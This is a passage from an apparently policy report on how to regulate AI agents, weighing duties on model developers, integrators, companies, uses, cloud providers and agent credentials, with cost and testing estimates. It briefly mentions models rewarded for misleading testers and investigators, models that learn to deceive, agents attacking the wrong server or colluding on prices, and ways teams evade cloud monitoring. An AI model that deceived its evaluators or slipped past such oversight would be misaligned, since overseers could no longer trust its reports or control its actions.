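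Matias and Zhang also explain why reports might be unreliable. There are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Reinforcement learning can also reward models for misleading testers and investigators. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest rules.

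ARI, an AI policy group, has proposed a voluntary national system that would accept reports from companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. It would also cover hazards that have not yet caused harm. If the start-up's agent tried to attack the wrong server and a firewall stopped it, the start-up could report the attempt without admitting to any damage. But careless companies are the least likely to use a voluntary system.

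### Keeping the model's developer responsible

Duties on integrators could give model developers an excuse to do less. If the start-up has to test its agent for hacking, the developer might argue that the start-up is now responsible for the agent's hacking, and the contract between them might support that argument. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service can include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. They also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to make modifications that the law barred the parent company from making.

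Some of the support for system-level duties comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Krier, who co-wrote the Epoch AI essay, and most of the Goemans team work at Google DeepMind. The team still wants developers to assess their models with standard scaffolds and inference budgets, and suggests that they help integrators by publishing detailed model cards and explaining the limits of their tests.

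Wang and colleagues also argue that model developers should not be exempt, because they are few, they control the core technology, and many other companies depend on them. But existing law may make it hard to hold them responsible. Under the American *component parts doctrine*, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from a larger product only if the part was defective, the integration made it defective, or the supplier substantially took part in the integration. Wang and colleagues think this doctrine does not work for general-purpose AI, because once somebody has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original from the changes.

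That argument is more convincing for fine-tuning than for scaffolds. If the weights have not changed, investigators can run the same model in another scaffold, or another model in the same scaffold, and see whether the failure happens again. They may still find that both the model and the scaffold contributed, as with GPT-5.4's poor results in CORE-Agent.

A sensible division would give each company duties that match what it knows and controls. The developer would test its model in good scaffolds, share its test methods with integrators, and warn them about modifications it knows are dangerous. The integrator would keep the harness record, repeat the relevant tests in its own system, and report incidents to the regulator and the developer. Neither company could substitute the other's report for its own.

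Open weights need separate treatment, because the developer no longer controls them. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 models they studied had an acceptable use policy, and such policies are often hard to enforce. They also point out that although a model card can pass on information, it cannot allocate responsibility between the developer and the people who build on its model. Legislation or an enforceable licence would have to do that.

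Liability could be shared too. Wang and colleagues explain that in product liability, an injured person can hold every company in the chain of sale liable, and the court leaves the companies to sort out who ultimately pays. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage and the start-up has only $1 million. The victim would lose $9 million if only the start-up were liable, but could recover the full amount if the model's developer were liable too. The developer could then try to get the start-up's share back.

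The drawback is that developers might respond by restricting what customers can build or by monitoring customers much more closely. Williams and colleagues warn that making developers responsible for modifications could strengthen their market position. A developer liable for every outside agent might decide to trust only its own agent with its best model.

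## What system-level duties would cost to administer

Splitting duties between developers and integrators works only if a regulator can tell who built which part of a system. The regulator would also have to find the integrators, get their systems tested, keep up with changes, and penalise companies that ignore the rules. The cost depends heavily on how many systems the duties cover.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

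The EU AI Act's duties depend on the difference between models and systems, but Sun and colleagues point out that the Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" without defining an "AI model". They reviewed 37 papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or something similar but only 43 of a model. Most official definitions go back to the OECD, whose 2024 document describes a model in several conflicting ways.

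Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, which gives a simple test. A system component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. Trained components that work only in combination count as a single model. Other components, such as the interface and the configuration that connects the parts, belong only to the system.

Suppose the start-up with the hacking agent adds four things:

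- **A standing prompt** that tells the model which flaws to look for. This is text, with no trained parameters, so it belongs to the system.
- **A retrieval index** of old vulnerability reports. This is data, so it is also outside the model. But the network that converts the reports into lists of numbers has trained parameters, so the system now contains a second model.
- **An adapter**, a small set of extra weights trained on successful attacks and attached to the original ones. It has trained parameters and cannot work alone, so it is part of the model.
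- **A router** that sends easy jobs to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Some single networks contain a router between specialised parts, and Sun and colleagues count all of that as one model. They don't classify a router between separate models, but their rule implies an answer. Each model works without the other, so they remain two models in one system. The router is a third model if it is a trained network, and configuration if it is a list of rules.

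This is clear enough to use, but it doesn't track risk. The prompt might improve the agent's hacking more than the adapter does, although only the adapter changes the model.

The system's outer boundary is harder to define. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools, or the data it retrieves, belong to the system at all. If the agent consults another company's vulnerability database, including the database would make the start-up responsible for changes it may never hear about. Excluding it could leave out the source of much of the agent's ability. As a practical compromise, the start-up could list each outside tool and its operator in the harness record without deciding whether the tool is part of its product.

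Courts can settle the boundary between model and system case by case. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write explicit text, but the court focused on what they had added or changed, including the system prompt and the safety settings. In the United States, a settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI restricted access to its database of faces but let it keep selling the recognition algorithm.

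Builders need to know their reporting duties before anything goes wrong, but Sun and colleagues think companies can divide those duties by contract, as long as each one falls to an identifiable party. A regulator could require every developer to document where its model ends, which would cost very little.

### Finding the builders

The best available count is of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined public software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP *server* is a small program that gives any compatible agent access to one or more tools.

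Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. Removing duplicates, documentation, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The total in January 2025 was about 4,900.

The number of systems could be much higher or lower than 177,000, because that figure counts tools. Each tool is a single function, such as sending an email or clicking a mouse, and the average server has about nine. One agent may use dozens of tools, thousands of agents may use the same tool, and a tool that nobody installs is not part of any system. The count also leaves out private tools, which matter most for a company's internal agents. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 servers, and a download shows that somebody installed a server but not whether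 an agent used it.

Matias and Zhang state that half of downloaded agents work in unconstrained environments. This figure seems to come from AISI's research, but the downloads in Stein's study were of tool servers, not agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reported a later and larger count, in which the software company Island scanned 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds. Island used a different method, so the difference from Stein's total does not measure growth.

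Figures for builders are no more precise. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Most of these organisations were probably building ordinary business software. A regulator setting up a register of capable agents would have to guess how large it would become.

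In China, generative AI services file with the national internet regulator, while applications that use a filed model through an API register with a local office. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports 796 services and 481 applications by the end of February 2026. The scheme shows that a government can run a separate, lighter process for products built on other companies' models. But it covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so it might not cover a hacking agent for business customers.

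The register has also grown steadily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that local offices registered 330 applications in 2025, about 27 a month. The totals imply 23 a month in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 49 more for March and April together. If the number of Chinese products built on these models has grown anywhere near as fast as the number of public agent tools, either the rule covers a small part of the market or many builders don't register.

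### Testing combinations

The GAIA experiment by Starace gives an idea of how much testing a regulator might need. Five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, required

5 × 3 × 139 × 3 = 6,255 runs

With 30 scaffolds, Starace's design would require 62,550 agent runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, Starace's original design would cost about $11,500 and the 30-scaffold version $115,000. If all 30 scaffolds changed every month and the regulator retested them each time, it would need about 750,000 runs a year, at a cost of $1.4 million.

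A national regulator could afford that, and an individual integrator would need to spend far less. Hardy and colleagues recommend testing a model in several scaffolds if the aim is to evaluate the model, but in an evaluation of a deployed system, the scaffold is part of what the test measures. The start-up would therefore test one model in one scaffold, which takes 417 runs and costs about $770. If customers can choose among five models for the main agent and five for its subagents, there are 25 combinations to test, which takes 10,425 runs and costs about $19,000.

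GAIA is cheap to run because software can mark the answers. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities need more time and expertise, as with GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser. Even in a simpler experiment, Starace ran out of credit with Anthropic partway through and had to modify the testing software so that Gemini could use Google's search tool alongside other tools. Still, Starace is an independent researcher, so a small company could probably manage a similar test.

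Reliable results require more runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on τ-bench without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. With a legal threshold of 0.8, the same system would have fallen below it the first time and above it the second. Small differences are especially hard to detect. If a regulator wanted to flag agents that succeed on 60% of tasks but not those that succeed on 55%, the test would need about 600 independent tasks to catch the stronger agent 80% of the time and wrongly flag the weaker one only 5% of the time, whereas OpenAI's own set of hacking challenges for Astra had 22.

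Regulators could save on testing by using fewer tasks, but shorter tests are better for ranking systems than for checking whether they have crossed a threshold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Keeping only tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and barely changed the agents' ranking. The same cut would reduce the 62,550 runs to between about 19,000 and 35,000. However, predictions of agents' scores became much less accurate when the scaffold changed. A regulator needs the score itself to tell whether a system has crossed a danger level, so it could use the shorter test to decide which systems to examine first, but not to clear them.

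### Screening for rare systems

Most agents pose little danger, so even an accurate quick test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 systems add frontier capability, meaning that they can do something dangerous that no developer's test had shown. A quick test that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 90, miss ten, and raise 999 false alarms, so about one in twelve flagged systems would be dangerous.

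More generally, the share of flagged systems that are dangerous is

s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

where b is the share of all systems that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless systems that it wrongly flags. Because b is so small here, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every dangerous system. If the test caught all 100, the share would rise only from 8% to 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%.

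If a specialist needed a week to examine each of the 1,089 flagged systems, the work would take about 23 person-years. A second quick test with the same error rates would reduce the list to 81 dangerous systems and ten harmless ones, but would raise the number of dangerous systems missed to 19. The second test would help less if both tests tended to misclassify the same systems, which is likely if they are based on similar tasks.

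A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. In Island's scan, 36% of server builds matched at least one rule the company had prioritised for security review. Island was looking for security weaknesses rather than dangerous capability, so the figure doesn't apply directly to capability screening. But a capability screen that flagged harmless systems at that rate would raise about 36,000 false alarms.

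Sorting systems by domain and permissions, the initial filter suggested in the previous section, would also produce errors. Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify tools and asked human experts to check samples. The experts agreed with 78% of its choices of task domain and 72% of its judgments about whether a server gave agents access to an open-ended environment, such as the whole web. They often disagreed with one another too, so some of these errors come from unclear categories and would remain even with a better classifier.

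### Keeping reports current

If an integrator makes an important change every m days and testing takes d days, the latest report describes the current version for a share of the time equal to

(m − d) / m

If a system changes every 30 days and testing takes ten days, its report is current two thirds of the time. A system that changes every week never has a current report, because a new version replaces the old one before the results are ready.

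Some agents can edit their own scaffolds, for example by writing a new tool or rewriting their instructions. Nobody seems to know how common this is. The closest evidence is Stein's finding that the share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. That mostly shows people using coding agents to write tools, rather than agents deciding to extend themselves. If agents started building tools whenever they needed them, many of those tools would never appear in a public repository, and Stein says monitoring public repositories would stop being useful.

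An integrator could instead report limits within which the agent may change. For example, the agent might be free to write tools that analyse files, but not to give itself network access or a larger budget. The integrator would test the agent with the most permissive settings the limits allow, and test it again only if the limits changed. This would greatly reduce the number of tests and work well for accidents that depend on permissions. It would work less well for capability, because an agent could still combine permitted tools and become much better at finding software flaws than it was in the test.

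Models that learn while people use them would raise a related problem. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that kept learning from everyday use. Some products come close. Cursor was updating its Tab model, which helps programmers write code, several times a day, and "memory" features carry information about a user from one session to the next.

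With true continual learning, every user might end up with a different model. A pharmaceutical company's copy could gradually acquire biological skills that the audited version lacked, or a user could accidentally weaken their copy's safeguards. Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how this could complicate liability. A developer trains its model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use makes it start discriminating. The agent caused the change but probably knows least about how to detect or prevent it. Regulators could demand continuous monitoring of every copy, but that would require watching what each person did with it.

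Continual learning would make both model-level and system-level reports out of date, so it is not a reason to prefer model-level reporting. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, an agent changes the system if it improves by keeping notes, and the model if it improves by updating its weights. A regulator worried about what the agent can do would want to know about both kinds of change.

### Small, foreign and anonymous builders

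A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is at least the cost of compliance:

p · F ≥ C

A fine deters only if its amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $20,000 and the chance of getting caught is 2%, the fine has to be at least $1 million. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank could not pay that, so the threat would have little effect. If the chance were 20%, a fine of $100,000 would be enough. Catching small builders more often therefore matters more than raising the maximum fine.

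Williams and colleagues expect high compliance costs to keep some downstream developers out of the market and to lead others to ignore the rules. They also warn that requiring more safety cases could lower their quality, since regulators would have less time for each and there may not be enough experts to write them. These predictions are reasonable, but Williams and colleagues do not estimate the cost of compliance, and they list the economic effects of such rules among the questions that need more research.

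The best argument that small firms would suffer most is that many compliance costs are fixed. A $50,000 bill for legal advice, record-keeping and testing would be 5% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year, and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. An exemption for small companies would solve this problem but also exempt the start-up with the hacking agent.

Rules are hard to enforce against foreign builders unless they sell something locally. A country can threaten to shut a foreign company out of its market, but that threat has little effect on someone abroad who gives code away. In Stein's data, about half of the downloads of servers with tools that act on the outside world came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5% from China. These figures come from a registry with mostly Western users and show where people installed the tools, not where the builders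 live.

Anonymous authors are even harder to regulate. A regulator could ask GitHub to remove a dangerous scaffold, but people who had already downloaded it would still have copies. A business that charges for subscriptions, as AlienChat did, has accounts and payment records that can lead investigators to its owners, but someone who publishes free code under a pseudonym may leave no comparable records.

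### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Aviation regulators already deal with products that combine parts from many companies. They require the supplemental certificates described earlier, and they also have a rule for how much scrutiny a modification needs. According to Williams and colleagues, a change is minor if it does not appreciably affect characteristics such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability. Regulators may treat a very extensive redesign as a new aircraft.

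European and British medicines regulators also sort changes by risk. A manufacturer can make a small adjustment to its process and notify the regulator, but it needs approval in advance for a change that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness.

In both industries, regulators judge a change by its effects. A similar rule for agents could treat a change as minor if it adds no new permissions and does not noticeably raise the agent's score on a short test of dangerous abilities. Connecting a calendar would then need only an entry in the harness record, while connecting a debugger to the start-up's agent might require full testing.

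The comparison with aircraft is less encouraging about cost. Aircraft often fly for decades, so the expense of certifying a part can be spread over many years, but a builder may replace a scaffold after a few weeks. Scaffolds are also harder to track, because people can copy them for free and post them online under false names, whereas aircraft parts are expensive to make and airlines have to account for the ones they install.

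### What would lower the cost

A narrow trigger would reduce the work most. Suppose a filter based on domain and permissions reduces the 100,000 systems to 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. The same quick test would find about 86 dangerous systems and raise 99 false alarms. Follow-up work would fall from 23 person-years to about four, but the regulator would miss four or five more dangerous systems than without the filter. If the filter kept only 75 dangerous systems, which is possible given how often Stein's experts disagreed with the classifier, the test would find about 68 instead of 86.

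Self-certification would move much of the remaining work to integrators, who would run the tests themselves and sign a statement of the results. This is fast, but an integrator has an incentive to choose easy tests or set up its agent badly, so someone would have to check the tests and the setup.

The regulator could do this by sampling. Suppose 10,000 integrators certify their systems and 500 of the statements are false. Auditing 200 at random would uncover about ten of these, enough to reveal a problem but leaving 490 undiscovered. Random sampling is even worse at finding rare dangers. A sample of 1,000 from the original 100,000 systems would contain one dangerous system on average, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. The regulator would do better to concentrate on systems with powerful tools, suspicious test results or previous incidents, and use a smaller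 random sample to look for problems those criteria missed.

*Shared test suites* would spare each integrator from designing its own tests. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Starace used Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute that includes ready-made versions of common benchmarks. But once test answers are public, models may learn them during training. GAIA's designers published the answers to one set of questions and kept the others secret, so developers have to submit their results for scoring. A regulator could do the same with tests of dangerous abilities, where publishing some of the questions might also help an attacker. It would need to replace the questions regularly, which takes expert time, but hundreds of integrators could share the cost.

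Reporting through model providers would help regulators find builders, because many agents run on a few model families. A model's developer could ask each large API customer for a harness record and pass it on to the regulator. Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Under EU law, suppliers must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and must report suspicious transactions and unusually large purchases.

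The start-up might be reluctant to hand its design to a company that sells a competing agent. It could instead send the record to the regulator and give the developer only a registration number, which the developer would check before granting access to its most capable models. This check would be much cheaper than searching the internet for unregistered agents, and losing access to the model would be a more credible threat to a small foreign company than a fine. The check would not work for builders who download open weights, since they do not need the developer's permission.

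## Duties on companies, uses, cloud providers and agents

A team that downloads open weights still needs chips to run them, and its agent still has to use other people's websites and servers. Governments could place duties on the cloud provider that rents out the chips, or set conditions for agents' access to those websites and servers. They could also regulate whole companies, whatever models and scaffolds they build, or certain uses of AI, regardless of who built the system.

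### Companies

*Entity-based regulation* covers a company because of a characteristic of the company itself, such as its research spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this approach suits frontier AI better than rules triggered by models or uses.

Their criticism of model-based rules starts with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

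Training compute is also getting harder to define. It can be unclear whether repeated work counts when a failed training run restarts from a saved copy, or whether a law covers a model built to a more efficient design that a covered model invented. The European Commission has since settled some such questions for the EU, but American states might each answer them differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. A law could instead name the dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for them, which is also a problem with triggers based on measured uplift.

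In one of their examples, a company has a powerful agent that knows nothing about unpublished research on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has learned some of it. Separate tests might find little danger in either, but a scaffold that let the agent consult the weaker model could be very dangerous. A regulator that supervised the company as a whole could ask about the combination.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They think five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and that this group changes much more slowly than the list of leading models.

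A covered company might have to disclose, at regular intervals, whether it had found major new capabilities in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had tested for them. Between disclosures, it might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, such as creating a new model, changing an old one, or building a new system around an old one. Under SB 53, a developer can argue that a new scaffold does not make a "substantially modified" model. That argument would not avoid this duty, which would apply whether or not the model counted as new. The company would still have to judge whether a gain was large, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities would remain difficult.

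They compare AI companies with banks. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A safe financial product can quickly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is like the financial product, because the developer can change the scaffold at any time. Open weights fit the comparison less well. As with a drug, the developer no longer controls them after release, but other people can keep making them more capable.

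The $1 billion threshold would miss small builders such as the start-up with the hacking agent, which spends far less than that. Even a very large scaffold company might not be covered, because the sample wording counts only spending on developing or training models. A firm that spent $2 billion a year on agents that run on other companies' models could argue that none of it counted. A legislature could cover that firm by including spending on agents, but lowering the threshold far enough to reach the start-up would bring back the problem of finding and supervising thousands of firms.

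Large companies might also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot with so few firms involved, and banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

Goemans and colleagues see entity-based rules as a foundation for other measures. For example, a company's internal policy could require a new review before the company gives a model much more time to reason or releases a scaffold with unexpected abilities. But such rules do not work well for open weights or for development spread across many people, where no single organisation is responsible. Goemans and colleagues also worry that licences would favour established companies and that compliance could turn into box-ticking. A high spending threshold largely solves the first problem, since newcomers would have no duties until they were very big. Box-ticking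 is harder to prevent. A company can appoint a chief risk officer and set up a safety committee without testing its model in even one additional scaffold, so the regulator would need to ask for test results as well as procedures.

SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which developers have extra duties, but a company must first train a large enough model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think combining a model trigger with duties that concern the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step.

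### Uses

*Use-based regulation* applies when somebody uses AI for a listed purpose, because the same agent can be harmless when it summarises a meeting and do serious damage when it decides who gets a loan. It leaves developers free to experiment, and it covers the loan decision whether the ability came from the model, the scaffold or the bank's own data. The regulator can ask the bank or its supplier to document the complete system, including the tools it uses for loans, but would learn much less about what the system could do in other jobs.

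The EU's high-risk rules are the main example. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the AI Act pays relatively little attention to deliberate misuse, which the code of practice for general-purpose models covers in much more detail. It argues that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, a fairly stable level of risk, and a clear division of responsibility among the companies involved, assumptions that all hold less well for agents.

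One example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude manage in 2025. Claude sold novelty metal cubes at a loss and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The product and its purpose were the same in both places, but it dealt with different people. A report on the agent's performance in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to its performance at the newspaper.

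Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that use-based rules burden far more people than rules for developers do. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill they discuss, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, although by their own account the bill's duties for users did not apply to small businesses. The objection still applies to larger employers. Such rules could also make companies move decisions about AI to senior management, although new technologies usually spread best through local experiments.

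A better-drafted law could cover only the final decision about whom to hire. But it still wouldn't address risks that arise before anyone uses the system. If a model learned during training to deceive people, an employer would have little chance of noticing and might be deceived too.

General-purpose agents are hard to cover with a list of uses. A short list keeps the burden low but misses an agent sold for "any office task". The Commission's draft guidance presumes that such an agent is high-risk, which covers more agents but gives the provider of an ordinary office assistant the same duties as a company that sells hiring software. Neither approach reaches people who build a scaffold to commit crimes, because they will not file an impact assessment.

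### Cloud providers

Cloud companies sell AI computing in two main ways. Some host a model that customers send text to, and these companies can usually read what passes between the scaffold and the model. Others only rent out chips, on which customers can run any model. They can see who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what customers run on them.

*Customer checks*, often called "know your customer" rules after those for banks, begin when somebody opens an account or rents more than a set amount of computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. As the law firm Baker Botts explains, these companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with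 cyberattacks. The rule would also let the department restrict access for particular people or countries, according to the National Law Review. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the rule.

The proposal would have missed most scaffolds. If a foreign team rented chips to run a downloaded model in a hacking scaffold, the cloud company would check the team's identity but would have no training run to report. An American team would not have to prove its identity. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that extending the checks to inference would be difficult, because training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other software. Goemans and colleagues add that critics consider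 customer checks incompatible with other rules, such as privacy law.

*Automated content review* would look at what customers do. Where the cloud company hosts the model, a program could scan requests and keep particular logs for inspection only when it found strong signs of a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Some providers already do something close to this, but how much an investigator could learn depends on how long they keep the records. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of retention. Google's standard period is 90 days. If an attack came to light four months later, the ordinary logs might all be gone.

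Reviewing content on rented chips would be much harder. Goemans and colleagues think it might require advances in *confidential computing*, in which special hardware keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine and can prove which program is running. In principle, a customer could prove that it was running an approved filter without showing anyone its data. Ansari estimates that this kind of proof is two to three years from practical use for inference, because cloud companies have not built the existing hardware into the services that run models. Even if the technology works, reviewing so much activity may be too expensive or illegal.

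*Monitoring compute patterns* means looking for unusual use, such as a new customer who suddenly runs hundreds of chips day and night, without reading any content. Goemans and colleagues think this could work for tasks that attract misuse and also benefit from a lot of inference, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but they doubt that such searches will always stand out. As more companies run agents around the clock, heavy use will become a weaker sign of misuse.

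The methods are most useful together. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers, and a content filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If 2% of honest customers have an unusual compute pattern in the same period, and the two signals are independent, only 20 customers will trigger both. In practice the signals are not independent, because a legitimate security company would trigger both for good reasons. Customer checks help in such cases, because the provider can leave the company alone once it has verified what the company does.

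Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial use. That doesn't mean those fifteen would stop a determined opponent, and none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that ran its own inference. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

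Some of these controls still work after a team changes the model. A team can fine-tune an open-weight model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, but the cloud company can still limit the team's use or close its account. These controls stop working if the team buys its own chips, moves to a provider in a country without such rules, or uses a model small enough for an ordinary computer. A team could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual, unless the providers share information.

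How serious these gaps are depends partly on how much inference an attack needs. Ord expects open-weight models to matter less if capability comes to depend on large amounts of inference during deployment. Goemans and colleagues worry that extra inference lets open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones. Both could be right. Anyone might be able to download the weights, but only people with access to a lot of chips could get the best results, and many of them would have to rent the chips.

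### Agents

Duties can also apply to an agent's interactions with the outside world. Goemans and colleagues call this "agent governance". An action, such as placing an order or asking to read a file, triggers the duty, regardless of which model or scaffold produced it.

An *agent identifier* lets people find out who is responsible for an agent. Suppose a hospital's agent orders supplies. It could present a digital credential showing that the hospital operates it, that a named manager authorised it, and that it may spend up to $500 before Friday. The supplier's server checks with the issuer that the credential is genuine, confirms that the order is within the limit, and logs the sale. If the agent starts ordering things the hospital doesn't need, the hospital can cancel the credential without shutting down everything else that runs on the same model.

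The spending cap in this example is an *access limit*. Other access limits might stop an agent from reading patient records, or from passing on more authority than it has. If the hospital's agent used a subagent to compare prices, the subagent would need permission to read catalogues but not to buy anything.

*Interaction protocols* are agreed formats for messages between agents. The supplier may use an agent too, and both sides need to know whether a message is a question or a binding order. A protocol can make mistakes easier to prevent and trace, but it cannot ensure that either agent makes good decisions.

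Some problems appear only when agents interact. For example, two pricing agents could behave well in separate tests but settle on high prices when they compete in the same market, even if nobody told them to collude. *Multi-agent tests* put several agents in one simulated environment to look for collusion, conflict and poor coordination. Goemans and colleagues want better tests of this kind because testing each model in isolation cannot reveal these failures.

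Agent credentials would mostly show a regulator who was responsible for an action and what the agent had permission to do. They would not show how capable the agent was, though a credential could include the number of a harness record that described the scaffold. Criminals would not apply for credentials. Websites could block unidentified agents from sensitive actions, but an agent could log in with a stolen password and pass as a person.

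By late 2026, most of the work in this area was voluntary and at an early stage. In February, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out plans for voluntary guidelines, open protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity to people and to one another. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. After reading the public comments, NIST noted that many of the problems were decades old and advised builders to start from those standards. It was still working out the principles on 27 October, in the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's work is not binding, but the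 law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers ask for.

Industry groups have moved at a similar pace. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, told NIST that people expect more detailed control over agents than today's identity systems provide. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that existing methods handle simple cases but don't settle how highly autonomous agents should pass authority to one another. Meanwhile, companies are selling products. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the chip maker's platform, which controls agents while they run and offers optional monitoring in the hardware.

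### A large developer and a small team

Suppose a developer that spends $5 billion a year on research releases a new version of its coding agent. The weights are unchanged, but an improved scaffold has made the agent far better at finding security flaws. Meanwhile, a team of five downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests, rents chips and builds a scaffold that works almost as well.

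| Duties on | Position in late 2026 | Large developer's coding agent | Small team with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Partly in SB 53, with a model trigger | Covered; the developer would have to disclose the gain | Not covered, because the team spends too little |
| Uses | In EU law, but the high-risk rules do not apply yet | Covered only if intended for a listed use | The same, and hard to enforce against criminals |
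| Cloud providers | US rule on customer checks proposed in 2024 | Adds little, especially if the developer owns its data centres | Could reveal who the team is and how much computing power it uses |
| Agents | Voluntary guidance and early products | Could link an action to the customer who ordered it | Works only where other services insist on credentials |

Duties on companies would help most with the large developer. A regulator would learn from them what the new scaffold had made possible, and agent identifiers would help investigators trace what customers did with it. For the small team, cloud checks on people who rent computing power have the best chance of working. Access limits on other people's servers could also stop some attacks, even if the cloud company noticed nothing. The smallest combination that covers both builders is therefore duties on companies and cloud checks.

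Under that combination, the regulator would still know a lot about the developer's scaffold and almost nothing about the team's. If the team were honest, duties on system providers could fill the gap. A cloud company could also ask anyone renting a large number of chips to declare whether they were running agents for hacking or biology and, if so, to supply a harness record. Criminals would lie, but a cloud company that discovered the lie would have a simple reason to close the account.

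Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that building all of these schemes at once could spread resources thin and create a confusing patchwork. They reply that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. But the schemes do not all have to start together. Duties on a few large companies would be fairly quick to set up, while content review on rented chips needs technology that is not ready.

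### Preparing for what gets through

If the small team owns its chips and works for a foreign government, none of these duties is likely to reach it. Nor are they likely to reach someone who runs a capable small model on a home computer and attacks systems that do not require credentials. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but they think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

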